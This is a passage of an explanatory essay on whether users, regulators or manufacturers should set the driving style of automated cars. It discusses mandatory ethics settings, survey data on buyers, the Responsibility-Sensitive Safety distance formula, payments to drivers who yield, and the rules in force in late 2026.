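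The legal argument applies less well here. Being late for work is not a necessity in the legal sense, and people don't sue over a 5-second delay. Users would be responsible for their choices in principle, but they would seldom face legal consequences unless they crashed or broke a traffic law.

Supporters of user choice can reply that the law could narrow the range of settings until the remaining choices do little harm. This is practical for speed, which police can measure, but harder for courtesy, because the same lane change may be harmless on one road and set off a wave of braking on another.

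### One mandatory setting

Gogoll and Müller argued in *Autonomous cars: in favor of a mandatory ethics setting* (2017) that personal settings would leave everyone in a prisoner's dilemma. In passages quoted in Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, they reason that some people would at first choose a car that sacrifices them to save a larger number, but would switch to selfish settings once they noticed selfish users taking advantage of them. As a result, more people would die in traffic. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected.

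A simple example shows why the dilemma arises. Suppose eleven people are in a crash, one in the car and ten on the road, and each is equally likely to be the passenger. An impartial car sacrifices its passenger, and a selfish car kills the other ten. The table gives one person's risk of death.

| That person's setting | If the other ten choose impartial cars | If the other ten choose selfish cars |
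|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 1 in 11 | Certain |
| Selfish | None | 10 in 11 |

The selfish setting lowers a person's own risk by 1 in 11 whatever the others choose. But if all eleven choose it, everybody's risk rises from 1 in 11 to 10 in 11.

The claim that personal settings end in a prisoner's dilemma holds for only some contests over road space, because the selfish choice in everyday traffic is not always the best one for the user. The pedestrians in this example cannot respond, but a driver at a ramp can insist too. In a game of chicken, insisting no longer benefits a driver once enough others insist, so the population settles into a mix of insisting and yielding. In some simulations, traffic even flows best when everyone changes lanes.

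A mandatory rule is also harder to write for traffic. "Minimise the harm" is a fairly clear instruction when the harm is a number of deaths. In traffic, the best following distance depends on how crowded the road is and how close the next ramp is, and a single setting cannot be adjusted for people who are late. A regulator could require a rule that adapts to the road, but would then have to choose and test it for many kinds of road.

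A warning from the philosopher Patrick Lin gives some support to the case for a mandatory setting. In the headline of a 2014 *Wired* article, he called adjustable ethics settings "a terrible idea." Contissa and colleagues report his argument that a manufacturer that lets users make an illegal choice is liable for it along with the user. This also applies to everyday driving. Tesla had to recall its rolling-stop function even though drivers had opted in to it.

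The main practical objection is that people might refuse to buy the cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys in the United States. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a later survey, participants imagined riding with another person, in some cases a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths.

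People were less likely to consider buying an automated car if regulation forced it to minimise deaths. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood was 59 without such a rule and 21 with one. If automated cars are much safer than human drivers, the rule could cause more deaths by delaying their adoption than it prevents in rare dilemmas.

*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a survey in the UK and Japan, reached a similar conclusion. Automated cars with a single mandated setting, whichever it was, attracted fewer potential buyers than one whose setting the survey left unspecified. Personal settings might therefore save the most lives, at least at first, by getting more people to use the cars.

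These answers concern cars that most participants had never tried, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that public opinion may change. The objection is also weaker for everyday driving. A rule that makes a car wait for a larger gap delays its owner by a few seconds, and many participants in simulator studies preferred a calmer car. Waymo's passengers already accept a driving style they cannot change.

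Bracanović raises another objection, based on autonomy, citing a German government ethics commission that considered it very paternalistic for the state to prescribe the correct choice between lives. But Bracanović also objects to selfish personal settings, because they use other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, and proposes giving cars no rule for choosing one life over another. This is compatible with Hölzer's proposal that a car facing a crash should brake by default and not swerve.

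That option is not available for everyday contests, because a car has to keep some distance from the car ahead even if it has no rule about whom to hit. If neither the user nor the state chooses that distance, the manufacturer does.

### A safety floor with free choice above it

Another proposal is to set a minimum level of safety and let users or companies choose any setting above it. In the MOBIL rule, for example, the politeness factor can vary but the limit on how hard the car behind must brake is fixed. Himmelreich gives an argument for having a minimum: buyers choose cars for many reasons besides safety, so leaving safety to the market would probably make the roads less safe than regulation or shared data would.

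The best-known attempt to define a floor is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns common-sense principles, such as not hitting the car ahead and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas that a computer can check.

For two cars in the same lane, RSS imagines a bad case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The follower takes some time to respond, and speeds up during that time. It then brakes at a moderate rate until it stops. The minimum distance is

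v₂t + ½at² + (v₂ + at)²/(2b) − v₁²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car ahead, v₂ the speed of the follower, t the follower's response time and a its acceleration during that time. The follower then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the car ahead brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms give the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last subtracts the distance in which the car ahead can stop.

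Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph) and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, so it covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake and is then travelling at 21 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead needs 25 metres, so the minimum distance is about 40 metres. The table repeats the calculation for harder braking. The last column assumes every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance.

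| Assumed braking of the follower (m/s²) | Minimum distance (metres) | Time gap (seconds) | Lane capacity (vehicles an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 2.0 | 1,590 |
| 6 | 22 | 1.1 | 2,670 |
| 8 | 13 | 0.6 | 4,040 |

Whoever chooses the assumptions therefore determines how assertively the car can drive. Under the same formula, a car must be cautious with the assumptions in the first row, but with those in the last row it can follow as closely as the shortest setting in the San Francisco commuting study. Increasing the response time from 0.5 to 1 second also raises the distance in the first row from 40 to about 57 metres.

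An optimistic assumption can also be dangerous. Suppose a car keeps a 22-metre gap because its software assumes it can brake at 6 m/s², but the road is wet and the car manages only 4 m/s². In the bad case, it hits the stopped car ahead at about 12 m/s, or 27 mph.

Supporters can reply that this openness is an advantage because, unlike a label such as "Hurry", a number such as 4 or 6 m/s² is something engineers can test, regulators can approve and the public can argue about. A regulator could also require a lower figure in rain.

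A floor prevents dangerous gaps, but it still allows safe lane changes that delay others by more time than they save the user. It may also become the usual setting, since drivers in the commuting study mostly chose the shortest gap available. If drivers did the same under RSS, few would use the settings above the floor, and the regulator's assumptions would in effect determine how most people drive.

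### Paying to go first

A safety floor doesn't show which driver is in a hurry. Suppose two drivers want the same gap, and the one who waits will lose 20 seconds. That delay costs 33 cents for a driver who values their time at $60 an hour and 6 cents for one who values it at $10. It would be best for the driver whose time is worth more to go first, but if an urgent setting is free, both can select it.

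A payment to the driver who yields can ensure that the gap goes to the driver who values it more. At a price of 20 cents, the first driver would rather pay than wait, and the second would rather wait and be paid. Each ends up about 14 cents better off than if the second driver had gone first without paying.

In the one-slot example, with a quarter of users running late, the highest average payoff was 2.5 seconds, when everyone yielded. If payments ensured that the slot always went to the user who valued it more, the average would rise to about 2.9 seconds. The payments don't change the average, because one user receives what another pays.

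The way the system sets the price affects whether people are honest. If the price is halfway between the two drivers' stated values, the hurried driver can pay less by understating their value, and the other can earn more by overstating theirs. If the hurried driver claims 11 cents and the other claims 28, the less hurried driver goes first. A fixed price removes this incentive, since neither driver can change it by lying, but it makes some worthwhile exchanges fail. At 20 cents, a driver who would lose 15 cents by waiting will not pay one who would lose only 5.

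In *Carrot and stick* (2018), Zimmermann, Schopf and colleagues tested rewards for yielding with 39 people in a driving simulator. Each participant supervised an automated car on a motorway. In some situations, a driver stuck behind a truck in the right lane asked the participant, in the left lane, to open a gap. Agreeing delayed the participant by 1 second and saved the other driver 11 to 17 seconds. In others, the participant was stuck behind the truck. The researchers created time pressure by offering a chance of a €50 voucher for arriving on time.

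Without a reward, participants accepted 67 per cent of requests. In the version with payments, everyone started with 100 points. A driver who asked for a gap paid 4 to 12 points, the driver who opened it received 3 to 9, and drivers further back who lost time received a share. Acceptance rose to 87 per cent.

The payments also discouraged unnecessary requests, which a free setting does not do. Participants who were running late asked for a gap in 90 per cent of situations, but those who were on time asked in 18 per cent.

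Reputation raised acceptance just as much. In another version, without payment, each car displayed a colour showing whether its driver had recently made room for others, and simulated drivers refused requests from uncooperative participants. Acceptance was 86 per cent. But requests were automatic in that version, so it did not test whether reputation would also stop people from asking when they had little need.

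The experiment is a limited guide to real roads. The other drivers were simulated and always accepted paid requests, and the researchers had told participants to aim for a high score. A real payment system might also attract people who get in the way on purpose, such as drivers who sit in the fast lane until others pay them to move.

A deeper objection is that a high bid may reflect wealth rather than urgency. Someone who normally values an hour at $10 might value it at $30 when about to miss a shift, but a richer driver with time to spare could still outbid them. Some participants in the simulator also questioned why they should have to pay for a lane change at all, and Himmelreich leaves open whether people should be allowed to buy their way through traffic.

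One reply is that the money, unlike a toll, goes to the driver who waits, so a poorer driver would at least receive compensation. Another is to use points that everyone receives in equal amounts and nobody can buy or sell, much as in the simulator. People would then spend points based on how urgent a trip is compared with their other trips. But a person who is always in a hurry would run out, even if all their trips were important.

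### What the law says in late 2026

Most existing rules assign responsibility for driving but do not directly specify who may choose a driving style. The main international rule for driver assistance is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect on September 22, 2024, in countries that apply it. It covers systems that control both steering and speed under a driver's supervision. CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, says that the driver remains fully responsible for monitoring the surroundings and the system.

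The proposal covers speed-limit assistance, safe-headway assistance and manufacturers' reports on safety-critical events, among other subjects, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Speed and headway are two of the main parts of a driving style. A proposed amendment from April 2026 would let cars stop asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads. This would change how drivers supervise the car, but would not determine who chooses its driving style.

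An older UN rule on steering, Regulation No 79, comes close to setting a legal minimum of courtesy. When a driver orders an automatic lane change, the car may begin it only if a vehicle approaching in the next lane would not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². That is stricter than the typical limit of 4 m/s² in the MOBIL rule. The European Union has also required speed-limit assistance in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can override it or switch it off.

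The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility from the user to a company, but only for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. Such a vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without human monitoring. The Act's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the company answers to the regulator.

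Under the Act, a company could presumably still offer several driving styles, but each would have to be legal and safe. A mode that deliberately breaks the speed limit would be hard to justify. The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Drivers who use assistance systems such as Tesla's remain responsible for speeding.

After a serious accident, China's government barred carmakers from advertising driver assistance as "smart" or "autonomous" driving, Hölzer reports. The ban may affect how much drivers trust these systems, but it does not limit the styles that drivers can select.

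The United States has no federal standard on who may set a car's driving style. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect, as it did with Tesla's rolling stops. Drivers are responsible for obeying state speeding laws even when an assistance system controls the speed.
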